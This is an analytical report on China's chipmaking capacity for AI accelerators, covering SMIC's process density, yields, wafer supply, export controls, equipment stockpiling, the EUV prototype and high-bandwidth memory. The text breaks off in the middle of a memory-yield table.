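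N+3 is about as dense as N6, with 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre against 107.7 million. Ahmad and Wagner calculated these figures by measuring standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic, rather than by counting the transistors on a whole chip. The figures are weighted averages, with a simple gate counting for 60 percent and a more complex memory element for 40 percent.

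Finer printing accounts for much of SMIC's progress since N+2. N+3's cells are 228 nm high, down from 252, and its gates are 57 nm apart, down from about 63. Together, these changes shrink a cell by 18 percent, which implies that N+2 had a density of about 93 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 also saves space through layout, for example by putting a gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor rather than to one side, as TSMC's N6 does.

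The density of SMIC's chips hasn't brought comparable efficiency. In the measurements that Ahmad and Wagner cite, the Kirin 9030's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while a low-power Apple core does 20 percent more integer work on 1 watt. They attribute the difference partly to Huawei's core designs and partly to Apple's use of newer TSMC processes. Huawei's Ascend chips have a different architecture but would face the same process disadvantage.

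| Process | Where it appears | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+1 | MinerVa Bitcoin miner (found in 2022) | no public figure |
| SMIC N+2 | Kirin 9000s, Mate 60 Pro (2023) | about 93 (implied) |
| SMIC N+3 | Kirin 9030, Mate 80 Pro Max (2025); Ascend 950 (2026) | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 | probably Ascend 970 (2028) | about 138 (projected) |
| SMIC N+5 | not known | about 164 (projected) |
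| TSMC N3P | Nvidia Rubin (2026) | 224 |

The N3P figure is from Epoch AI, and the projections are from Ahmad and Wagner. Epoch AI gives almost the same density for N+4, 137 million.

### Is N+3 a 7 nm or a 5 nm process?

In the forum post *Kirin 9030*, Chen called the Mate 80's processor SMIC's first "5 nm class" phone chip when the phone came out. TechInsights measured the chip and disagreed, describing N+3, the process used to make it, as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm process that is well short of 5 nm at TSMC or Samsung. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* also compared N+3 with improved 7 nm processes, while Tom's Hardware placed it between 7 and 5 nm.

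How advanced SMIC's N+3 process is depends on which feature is compared. By gate pitch, it is no finer than TSMC's N6. By the spacing of its M0 wires, it would be among the most advanced processes in the world, since they are closer together than the 36 nm that Intel uses in its Panther Lake processors, made on its new 18A process. But these wires only connect transistors within a cell, and Intel can space them further apart because it has moved the power supply to the back of the wafer.

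Transistor density is the fairer test because it combines several dimensions. Ahmad and Wagner equate their projected density for N+4, 138 million transistors per square millimetre, with that of TSMC's 5 nm process. N+3 reaches 82 percent of that figure and closes slightly less than half the gap between N+2 and N+4, so "improved 7 nm" seems a better description of it than "5 nm". Huawei's roadmap, as Epoch AI reports it, gives 155 million for its 2025 phone chip, which would make N+3 denser than TSMC's 5 nm process. Huawei presumably counts differently, since the teardown of the 2025 chip found a much lower density.

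For accelerators the label matters less than the twofold gap in density with N3P, the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's Rubin.

### What DUV can still deliver

James thought in 2023 that multipatterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and potentially 3 nm, but with lower yields and higher costs. The measurements of N+3 show what would cause both.

In the path to N+4 that Ahmad and Wagner sketch, SMIC would reduce the cell height from 228 to 198 nm and the gate pitch from 57 to 54 nm. The wire pitch would have to shrink to about 35 nm in the M2 layer and 36 nm in M1. Double patterning works only down to a pitch of about 38 nm, so both layers would need quadruple patterning. N+4 would have three quadruple-patterned wiring layers, compared with one in N+3. SMIC could avoid quadruple patterning in M1 by using a 54 nm pitch, but designers would then have less freedom in connecting the transistors. The smaller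 cell height and gate pitch would raise transistor density by about a fifth. Ahmad and Wagner expect the move from N+3 to N+4 to take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3 and to leave less margin for error. Rajesh Krishnamurthy of TechInsights, quoted by Tom's Hardware, already expects "significant yield challenges" for N+3 because of its tight wiring.

N+5 would need a different approach, since even manufacturers with EUV have found 48 nm to be the practical limit for gate pitch. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that SMIC could move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, as Intel has done. The wires on the front could then be slightly further apart, which would make them easier to print. But for another gain of about a fifth, SMIC would have to thin the wafer, line up the back with the front and add new layers to the back.

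SMIC's N+5 process would have 164 million transistors per square millimetre, less than three quarters of the density of TSMC's N3P. Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade, because Chinese EUV machines are unlikely to arrive before then. It expects TSMC's processes to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout that period, with a 1.6 nm-class process in production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029.

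James suggests that China could ignore the profit motive and produce such chips anyway. Subsidies can pay for expensive wafers, but they help less with machine time, because each extra exposure occupies a scanner that could be printing another wafer, and SMIC can't freely buy more of the best scanners.

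## Wafer capacity and yield: how many working dies can be made

SMIC does not publish how many 7 nm-class wafers it processes or what share of the dies on them work. But a standard method can estimate the yield of a large die from that of a small one made on the same process, and it largely explains the design of the Ascend 950.

### Good dies per wafer

If defects fall at random on a wafer, and any one of them ruins the die it lands on, then:

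yield = exp(−die area × defect density)

A die twice as large works only if both halves are free of fatal defects. If 70 percent of small dies work, only 49 percent of dies twice that size will (0.7 × 0.7).

Epoch AI applies this to Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor, which measures 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². It assumes that 70 percent of these dies work, which gives:

defect density = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 defects per cm²

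At that density, 18 percent of the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's 400 mm² dies. Larger dies also leave more unused space at the edge of a round wafer. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 whole dies of the larger size or 143 of the smaller. Huawei would therefore get about 14 working dies per wafer for the 910C and 50 for the 950, about three and a half times as many with the smaller die.

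Huawei gets more computing power from a wafer of smaller dies, even though each die is less powerful. Each accelerator uses two dies, so one wafer supplies enough for seven 910Cs or 25 950s. A 910C scores about 12,500 under the American export rules and a 950 about 8,000, so by that measure the wafer of 950s has 2.3 times as much computing power. SMIC makes the 950 on N+3, whose tighter wiring may well cause more defects than N+2 did. But the defect density would have to rise by about 80 percent, to 0.47 per cm², to eliminate the advantage. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also discusses using advanced packaging to join smaller dies as a way around the limits of SMIC's process. The drawback is that the wafer of 950s needs 25 sets of memory instead of seven.

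These results all depend on an assumed yield of 70 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher yield.

| Assumed phone-chip yield | Defects per cm² | Yield at 665 mm² | Good dies per wafer | Yield at 400 mm² | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51 | 3% | 3 | 13% | 19 |
| 70% | 0.26 | 18% | 14 | 35% | 50 |
| 85% | 0.12 | 45% | 36 | 62% | 89 |

Huawei gains more from shrinking the die when the process is worse. The smaller die gives nearly seven times as many good dies in the top row and about two and a half times as many in the bottom row.

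The formula probably underestimates the yield of large dies. Real defects tend to cluster, so they spoil fewer dies than the same number spread evenly would. Designers can also make a damaged die usable by switching off its faulty cores. Nvidia does this routinely. The H100's die has 144 processor blocks, but the fastest version of the chip uses only 132.

### Reported yields

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier. In late 2025 Bloomberg put the yield of Cambricon's best chips, which SMIC makes, at about 20 percent. A 20 percent yield on a 665 mm² die corresponds to a 72 percent yield on a phone chip, and a 40 percent yield corresponds to 83 percent. Epoch AI's assumption is therefore near the low end of the reported yields.

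Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The Huawei figure is also weak evidence about SMIC's wafers if most of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, and it could include packaging losses.

Analysts agree that yields are low but seldom publish a number. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis blame poor yields on an immature process, export controls and large dies. Zafar reports in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* that the bank cut its revenue forecast because of yield problems.

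One widely repeated forecast of Huawei's die output is inconsistent with the yield it assumes. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes to SemiAnalysis the claim that Huawei would get over five million 910B dies in the last quarter of 2026 if SMIC gave Ascend half its output, even with a yield below 50 percent. SemiAnalysis estimates capacity that year at 60,000 wafers a month. Half of that is 90,000 wafers a quarter, enough for 7.2 million dies, so five million working dies would require a yield of 69 percent.

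### How many wafers China can process

Estimates of capacity differ even more than estimates of yield, partly because they count different things.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafer starts a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, and called the estimate conservative. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, a Nikkei Asia report from February 2026, gives a much lower figure for the whole country, based on two unnamed people who told Nikkei that China was producing fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years.

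Nikkei gave no unit of time for its figures. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* treats them as monthly, which must be right. At the yield assumed above, a wafer holds about 320 good phone processors, so 20,000 wafers a year would supply only 6.4 million phones, while Huawei sells tens of millions a year.

| Estimate | What it counts | Wafers per month |
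|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | SMIC, 7 nm and below | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Nikkei Asia (KrASIA) | China, roughly 7 and 5 nm-class | under 20,000 in early 2026; target of 100,000 in one to two years |
| UBS (Tom's Hardware) | China, 28 nm and below | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; target of 150,000–160,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley (Zafar) | SMIC, AI chips only | 18,000 at best by 2027 |

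The UBS estimate suggests that SemiAnalysis's is too high, because UBS covers a wider range of processes and still arrives at a figure no higher. But the gap with Nikkei's estimate may partly reflect the difference between machines installed and wafers produced. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance and might not be able to use it that year, because the machines that go with it had not arrived. A capacity estimate based on scanners would include a production line waiting for those machines, but one based on finished wafers would not.

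Even the low figure implies a lot of logic dies. At 20,000 wafers a month, there is room for 1.6 million 910-series dies, of which about 280,000 would work at an 18 percent yield. That is 3.4 million working dies a year, in line with 3DTested's reading of several million chips a year. Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which can't be right for the 910-series die they were discussing. With the 950's smaller die, the same wafers would give about 12 million good dies a year, far more than Huawei has memory for.

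SMIC won't remain the only producer. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, previously made only older kinds of chip. Nikkei's sources say it joined the 7nm effort under government pressure and with technical help from Huawei. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions a figure of several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

Huawei is also building up factories that are effectively its own, though not always formally. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought these plants' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. That looks premature given a February 2026 Nikkei report, which describes one Huawei-linked company, PengXinWei, as a base for research and test production. Another, Dongguan Guangmao, was founded only in late 2023 and was still preparing to make chips more advanced than 10 nm.

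### SMIC's full factories

SMIC used 97.3 percent of its capacity in the third quarter of 2026, up from 93.7 percent in the second, according to the Chinese financial news report *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (凤凰网, 2026). In August, TrendForce had described the company as close to its practical ceiling, with a target of 95 percent.

SMIC's company-wide utilisation is weak evidence about its 7 nm-class lines. Its total capacity is equivalent to nearly 500,000 300 mm wafers a month, so even SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 advanced wafers would be only 12 percent of it. If every other line was full, the advanced lines could have been running at 78 percent with the same overall figure. Utilisation also counts wafers regardless of how many of their dies work.

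The extra demand was largely for chips used alongside AI accelerators. Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, quotes Zhao on unexpectedly strong orders for power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. SMIC makes most of these on older processes. Phones accounted for 14.3 percent of its wafer revenue, down from 21.5 percent a year earlier, but this drop did not necessarily free any 7 nm-class wafers for AI. 付 and 王 (2026), in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*, a broker's note, report that SMIC is moving capacity from phone and consumer chips to specialty memory and power chips.

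SMIC has been able to charge more because its factories are full. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company raised wafer prices in August and told customers to expect "fairer pricing". Further increases were taking effect in batches by November, according to 付 and 王. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC's average revenue per wafer rose about 11 percent in a year, though part of the rise came from a change in what it sells.

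Zhao expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that will last until the middle or second half of 2028. SMIC can't add capacity quickly, because some of the equipment it orders now takes more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista (2026), in *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*).

### Eight months from wafer to accelerator

JP Morgan estimated in 2025 that SMIC needs six months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend dies, and that packaging and assembly take another two. By 3DTested's figures, TSMC takes 90 to 100 days to process a 7 nm-class wafer, and advanced packaging adds 30 to 60 days. SMIC therefore takes about twice as long to process a wafer, and eight months in total instead of four or five. Accounts of JP Morgan's estimate sometimes compare the eight months with three at TSMC, but the three months exclude packaging.

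Multipatterning probably contributes to SMIC's slow production but can't fully explain it, because TSMC's first 7 nm processes also needed it and were much faster. 3DTested suggests that SMIC may have too few of the best scanners, or that its factories may be generally less efficient.

A long production time delays the benefit of any expansion, although it does not in itself reduce the number of wafers a factory finishes each month. If JP Morgan is right, the Ascends that Huawei completes in 2026 come from wafers that SMIC started between about May 2025 and April 2026, so capacity added in the summer of 2026 contributes nothing to that year's total. A long production time also puts more unfinished wafers at risk when something goes wrong. At 20,000 starts a month, SMIC would have about 120,000 wafers in progress, and a fault in an early step could spoil thousands of them before anyone tested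 a finished die.

### Competition for wafers

Chinese chip designers used to have TSMC or Samsung manufacture their chips by default. Most of those designing AI chips now need SMIC. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than design ability.

Nikkei's sources say that central and local governments help decide how much wafer capacity each company receives, so it is not allocated by price alone. Huawei comes first, followed by Cambricon, then Alibaba's T-Head, Sugon and smaller designers such as Moore Threads and MetaX. A good design may be of little use to a lower-priority company until it receives capacity.

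In 2025, JP Morgan forecast that Huawei would receive 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories in 2026 and Cambricon 300,000 to 350,000, counted as if each die measured 700 mm². At the defect density used above, a wafer yields about 12 good dies of that size, so the two companies together would need roughly 8,000 wafers a month. Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 would cover this, but would leave much less for everyone else than SemiAnalysis's estimate would.

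Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg report that Cambricon planned to deliver about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than three times its 2025 output. Up to 300,000 of them would be its most advanced models, the Siyuan 590 and 690.

Huawei's phone chips and AI chips draw on the same supply of wafers. On the assumptions used here, every 10 million Kirin phone processors take about 31,000 wafers, which could instead hold 1.6 million good Ascend 950 dies, enough for nearly 800,000 accelerators before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues argue that small phone chips made better business sense for SMIC while yields were poor, and that this kept Ascend's share of its capacity low. They also think Huawei has no strategic reason to keep making so many phone chips. Oppo and Xiaomi can have theirs made at TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if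 Huawei gave up some of its wafers, though Huawei would lose sales to those rivals.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC's yields at first, because it had a stock of more than 2.9 million TSMC dies, by Patel and colleagues' count. Both the 910C and the 910B use this die, but the 910B needs only one. To make 2.9 million dies at an 18 percent yield, SMIC would need about 205,000 wafers, or 17,000 a month for a year. That would be most of the advanced output Nikkei reported for all of China.

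The orders came through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with a maker of Bitcoin-mining hardware. TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B in the autumn of 2024 and found a die from TSMC, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The die matched one that TSMC had made for Sophgo, according to sources cited in a Reuters report carried by The Japan Times (2025). TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nm or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it added Sophgo to the Entity List.

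heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that TSMC denied supplying Huawei after September 2020, and that Sophgo said it had given TSMC proof that it had nothing to do with the matter. Huawei denied ever launching the 910B. The physical evidence that TSMC made the die is strong, but it is harder to establish what TSMC knew, since a foundry can't tell from a design who drew it or who will use it. Still, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the order should probably have raised alarms, because a little-known company had submitted an expensive design with tens of billions of transistors.

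Reuters' sources said in April 2025 that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the American inquiry. US law allows a penalty of twice the value of the transactions, and Epoch AI values Huawei's purchases through Sophgo at roughly $500 million, which would explain the $1 billion figure. In the largest comparable case, the hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei. No outcome of the TSMC inquiry appears to have become public by early December 2026.

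Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's stock of TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026, and their shipment figures roughly support this. They estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If a fifth of packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies over the two years. If all of these had come from TSMC, only 100,000 to 400,000 would have been left at the start of 2026. But SMIC was also making Ascend dies, so the stock may have lasted longer. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei uses up the remainder during 2026.

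Huawei may still have other chips made in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC has made Huawei's data-centre processors and the switches for its large clusters, with the orders placed through shell companies. That would leave more of SMIC's wafers for accelerators. In November 2026 Washington tightened the checks again, and foundries can no longer rely on a customer's own account of what a chip can do. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, including 16 and 14 nm chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). If the pause lasts, some of those designers will probably turn to SMIC as well.

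## Chipmaking equipment: imports, stockpiles and Chinese replacements

SMIC can take on more customers only if it gets more machines, and it still depends on foreign suppliers for the most important ones. It needs scanners, etching and deposition machines, and ion implanters, which fire charged atoms, such as boron, into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It also needs inspection machines to find defects and measure the lines, so engineers can work out which of several hundred steps is ruining dies.

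### What Chinese toolmakers can replace

| Machine | Main foreign suppliers | Chinese makers | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | SMEE, Yuliangsheng, Aishengna | first five immersion scanners in factory tests at 28 nm |
| Etching | Lam Research and Applied Materials (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | AMEC, Naura | at or near the level advanced chips need |
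| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Naura, Piotech | at or near the level advanced chips need |
| Inspection | KLA (US) | Skyverse, Jingce | mostly older processes |
| Ion implantation | Applied Materials, Axcelis (US) | Kingstone, CETC | mostly older processes |

Multipatterning suits Chinese toolmakers because it shifts work from the scanner to etching and deposition, where they are strongest. The table's ratings for etching and deposition come from ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, which adds that the Chinese machines may process fewer wafers an hour and that their makers could not quickly replace whole fleets of foreign machines.

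There is less evidence from production lines. In December 2025, people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Naura was testing its etchers on SMIC's 7 nm line, after getting them to work at 14 nm. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that Chinese toolmakers now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, but this shows little because KLA mainly makes inspection equipment. SiCarrier, the toolmaker with ties to Huawei, has raised $2.8 billion and shown nearly every kind of chipmaking machine at trade fairs, according to Patel and colleagues, but these displays are little evidence of how the machines will perform in a factory.

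Lithography is much further behind. SMEE, a Shanghai company founded in 2002, spent two decades developing scanners, but its best commercial model was suited to chips of about 90 nm. *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (Potkin, July 2026) identified a little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, as the maker of China's first immersion scanners. Aishengna had absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of SiCarrier, and planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Two days later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that the first five had reached customers. ASML makes about 130 a year, by James's count.

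A 28 nm chip needs only one exposure for most layers. To make 7 nm-class chips, the same machine would have to align successive patterns to within about 2.5 nm, consistently across wafers for months. Potkin's source said the machine needs more testing and remains far from ASML's models. JP Morgan analysts also warned against confusing a handful of machines with high-volume manufacturing.

ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents the new scanners as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group predicted in June that China would not make immersion scanners on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s, and it put ASML's market share at 98.7 percent. Five machines on trial don't refute that prediction, though twenty that SMIC could use for production would come much closer. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion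 DUV* (James, 2026) includes a separate forecast that the first viable Chinese scanner for 7 nm chips will arrive by 2038. James also notes that Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion scanners require, so a factory using only Chinese scanners would still need foreign chemicals.

### How the factories kept growing

China spent $38 billion on imported chipmaking equipment in 2024, equal to 39 percent of the main suppliers' worldwide revenue, according to a House committee report cited in NTD's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Tougher Curbs on Chinese Chipmaking Tools*. In 2025, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA still took in a combined $19 billion in China, Tom's Hardware reports, even though direct shipments of tools from the United States fell by 34 percent. Shipments from the companies' factories in Asia probably explain much of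 the difference.

Chinese customers provided about a third of ASML's sales in 2025 and, by Potkin's figures, roughly 16 percent in the first half of 2026. ASML had forecast about 20 percent for the year. The AI boom has raised ASML's sales elsewhere, so China's share could have fallen without a large drop in the number of machines it buys.

Much of the earlier buying was deliberate stockpiling. According to Patel and colleagues, the US government signals new controls months in advance and usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies on the understanding that their governments will adopt similar rules. Those governments do so six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories rush to order years' worth of equipment, and American suppliers lose sales to Japanese competitors, several of which now get more than 40 percent of their revenue from China. Neither the Netherlands nor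 Japan has matching rules on re-exports, so a restricted machine can also reach China through a third country.

Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but spent $7.3 billion on it in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest customer. Patel and colleagues suspect that Chinese companies may have diverted more than $30 billion of imported tools to factories like Huawei's. That would be most of a year's imports, so it seems high unless it covers several years. But such diversion is plausible, because American rules apply to named companies and to factories that make advanced chips, and a buyer can set up a new company or say that a machine is for older chips. In a statement published by Senate Democrats, the senators behind a bill to tighten the controls complain that Beijing uses front companies to get around this patchwork.

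Stockpiling works especially well for scanners because a factory needs so few. If a 7 nm-class wafer takes 40 immersion exposures, and a scanner rated at 330 wafers an hour averages 60 percent of that rate, the scanner can make about 143,000 exposures a month, enough for 3,600 wafers. At that rate, 17 scanners could print the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis estimates for SMIC in 2026. The true number must be higher because factories reserve particular scanners for particular layers to keep the alignment consistent, but even 50 would be well under half of ASML's annual output. According to Patel and colleagues, ASML could still legally sell its NXT:1980 series, which can do this work, to China and even to some SMIC factories in 2025.

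Export controls also leave a gap for parts. An etching machine contains valves, pumps and vacuum chambers from specialist suppliers, and Patel and colleagues point out that some of these suppliers, such as VAT Group in Switzerland, operate under no comparable controls. A Chinese toolmaker can therefore build its own machine around imported components.

The stockpiled machines also need constant maintenance. American companies are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, and ChinaTalk reports that they keep full-time staff there to calibrate machines and swap parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without that staff. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and could do the same job for a new employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace. A DUV scanner's laser wears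 out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. Beijing RSLaser might be able to replace them as a supplier, though how well is unknown.

### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced a bill aimed at these gaps in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would write existing American controls on tools into law, so that a president could no longer relax them alone. According to ChinaTalk, the original version gave allies 150 days to adopt equally strict rules, including a ban on servicing. If they refused, Washington would impose the rules on their companies through the foreign direct product rule, which it used in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

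The proposed MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, presumably roughly everything the company sells in China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). The Dutch government called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister planned a trip to Washington in December to lobby against the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner said allies should agree on such controls together (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

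The measure is in the text of the annual defence bill that a senior House Republican released on 8 December, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, had suggested that it might slip into 2027. The House had not yet voted on the bill when they wrote. McGuire, who favours the controls, told them that negotiators had softened the bill, though it would still ban the use of American technology in several critical tools that suppliers can now sell to China. They don't say whether the bill still includes the servicing ban, without which it would do little about the scanners China already owns.

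### The EUV prototype

A law against DUV sales would matter less if China had its own EUV machines. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, had reverse-engineered the company's design. The machine fills nearly an entire factory floor, while ASML's is about the size of a school bus. It had generated EUV light but had not made a working chip, and in August 2026 James still described it as a prototype that had produced no chips.

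The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. One of them said the eventual aim was to make advanced chips on entirely Chinese machines. The prototype falls short of that because its builders salvaged parts from old ASML machines, bought others second-hand through intermediaries, and used restricted components from Nikon and Canon. These sources are unlikely to provide enough parts to equip a factory.

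The engineers first need a much more powerful EUV light source before they can start production. In ASML's machines, a laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that emits EUV light. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled a source with an output of 15 watts and, it claimed, 90 percent Chinese parts. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts the source three to five years from mass production. ASML's customers did not use EUV in volume until its sources reached about 250 watts. If exposing a wafer takes 15 seconds at 250 watts, it takes 250 seconds at 15 watts, and the scanner can print at most 14 wafers an hour instead of 170. The output of the Shenzhen machine is not public.

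Glass absorbs EUV, so the machine steers the light to the wafer with about ten mirrors in a vacuum. Even an excellent mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, so less than 3 percent remains after ten of them. Mirrors that reflected 65 percent would deliver less than half that amount, and any unevenness in them would blur the pattern. Zeiss, the German company that supplies ASML, takes months to make these mirrors. Reuters' sources named optics as the main reason the prototype lags, although a state institute in Changchun had connected the light source to a working optical system.

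Finally, the machine has to run reliably, because downtime reduces the number of wafers it can print. Every droplet leaves debris that can coat the nearest mirror. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that he would consider the project meaningful progress if the light source had enough power, was reliable and didn't cause too much contamination.

ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers sold the first commercial chips made with EUV in 2019. At that pace, a 2025 prototype would lead to commercial chips in 2043. China should be faster because, as Koch notes, it knows the technology works and has machines to copy. But the 2028 target allows three years, a sixth of the time ASML took, and covers only working chips, with volume production to come later.

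### State money and guaranteed customers

The state invests in the industry mainly through the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or Big Fund. Its third phase began in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), only a quarter more than China spent on imported tools that year. Patel and colleagues report that $2 billion of this went to the memory maker CXMT. Other state money goes directly to toolmakers. *China's DUV shock* (Li, 2026) gives Aishengna's registered capital as 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion), roughly the price of four of ASML's EUV machines.

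Toolmakers may need customers more than capital, because engineers improve a machine by watching it run in a factory, and the factory loses wafers while they learn. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had begun to approve new production lines only if at least half of their equipment would be Chinese. Officials have not published the rule, and they reportedly relax it for advanced lines where no adequate Chinese machine exists. The rule therefore probably helps most on lines for older chips, but a new scanner or implanter would have to be proven on those lines first anyway.

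### Did the controls slow China or build its tool industry?

Some of the best evidence that the controls slowed China comes from inside the country. Three people told Reuters that export restrictions had held back China's self-sufficiency in chips for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. At least two of them were familiar with the EUV project, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the controls' effect. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, went further and called the tool controls critical to America's lead in AI computing power (Manufacturing Dive), but it said so in support of the MATCH Act.

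IO+ (2025) took the opposing view after the prototype became public, arguing that the blockade acted as a catalyst. The timing fits this view. The United States began pressing the Dutch to withhold EUV machines in 2018, and in 2019 China started recruiting chip experts from abroad with signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Huawei's spending on tools rose sharply after the 2022 controls. But China had been trying to build this industry for much longer. SMEE and the etching company AMEC date from the early 2000s, and the first Big Fund from 2014. The controls mainly gave factories that had preferred proven foreign machines a reason to try Chinese ones.

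The balance between the two effects seems to depend on the machine. Chinese etching and deposition companies were already fairly close to their rivals, so they gained customers when Washington barred American firms from the advanced factories. In lithography, the same pressure and a great deal of state money had produced five scanners on trial at 28 nm by the summer of 2026. A wider ban on etching machines would probably delay China only briefly and cost Applied Materials, Lam and Tokyo Electron a lot of revenue. A ban on immersion scanners, and above all on their lasers and other spare parts, would be much harder for China to work around.

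## High-bandwidth memory: stockpiles, Chinese production and substitutes

Extra scanners alone would not give Huawei more accelerators, because it has been shorter of memory than of logic dies. Patel and colleagues note that in the 2025 trade talks China asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This suggests that Beijing also saw memory as the more urgent need, though it may have left out the other two requests partly because it thought Washington would refuse them.

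### Building a stack

HBM begins as DRAM wafers much like those for ordinary computer memory. The extra steps are:

1. An etching machine cuts thousands of deep, narrow holes into each wafer, and other machines fill them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), will carry data and power between the layers.
2. The factory glues the wafer to a carrier for support and grinds down the back until only tens of micrometres of silicon remain. This exposes the far ends of the vias.
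3. It tests the dies, saws the wafer apart and keeps the good ones.
4. A bonding machine stacks eight or twelve of them on a base die, which manages the traffic with the processor. Tiny solder bumps join each layer to the next.
5. The factory tests the finished stack.

The vias allow a very wide connection. A stack of HBM3E, the generation CXMT has just started making, has 1,024 data lines, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. The stack can therefore transfer up to about 1.2 terabytes a second. A standard server memory module has only 64 data lines.

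The drawback is that one bad layer usually ruins the whole stack, including the good dies in it. If every layer has the same independent chance of coming out right, then:

stack yield = (yield per layer)^(number of layers)

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
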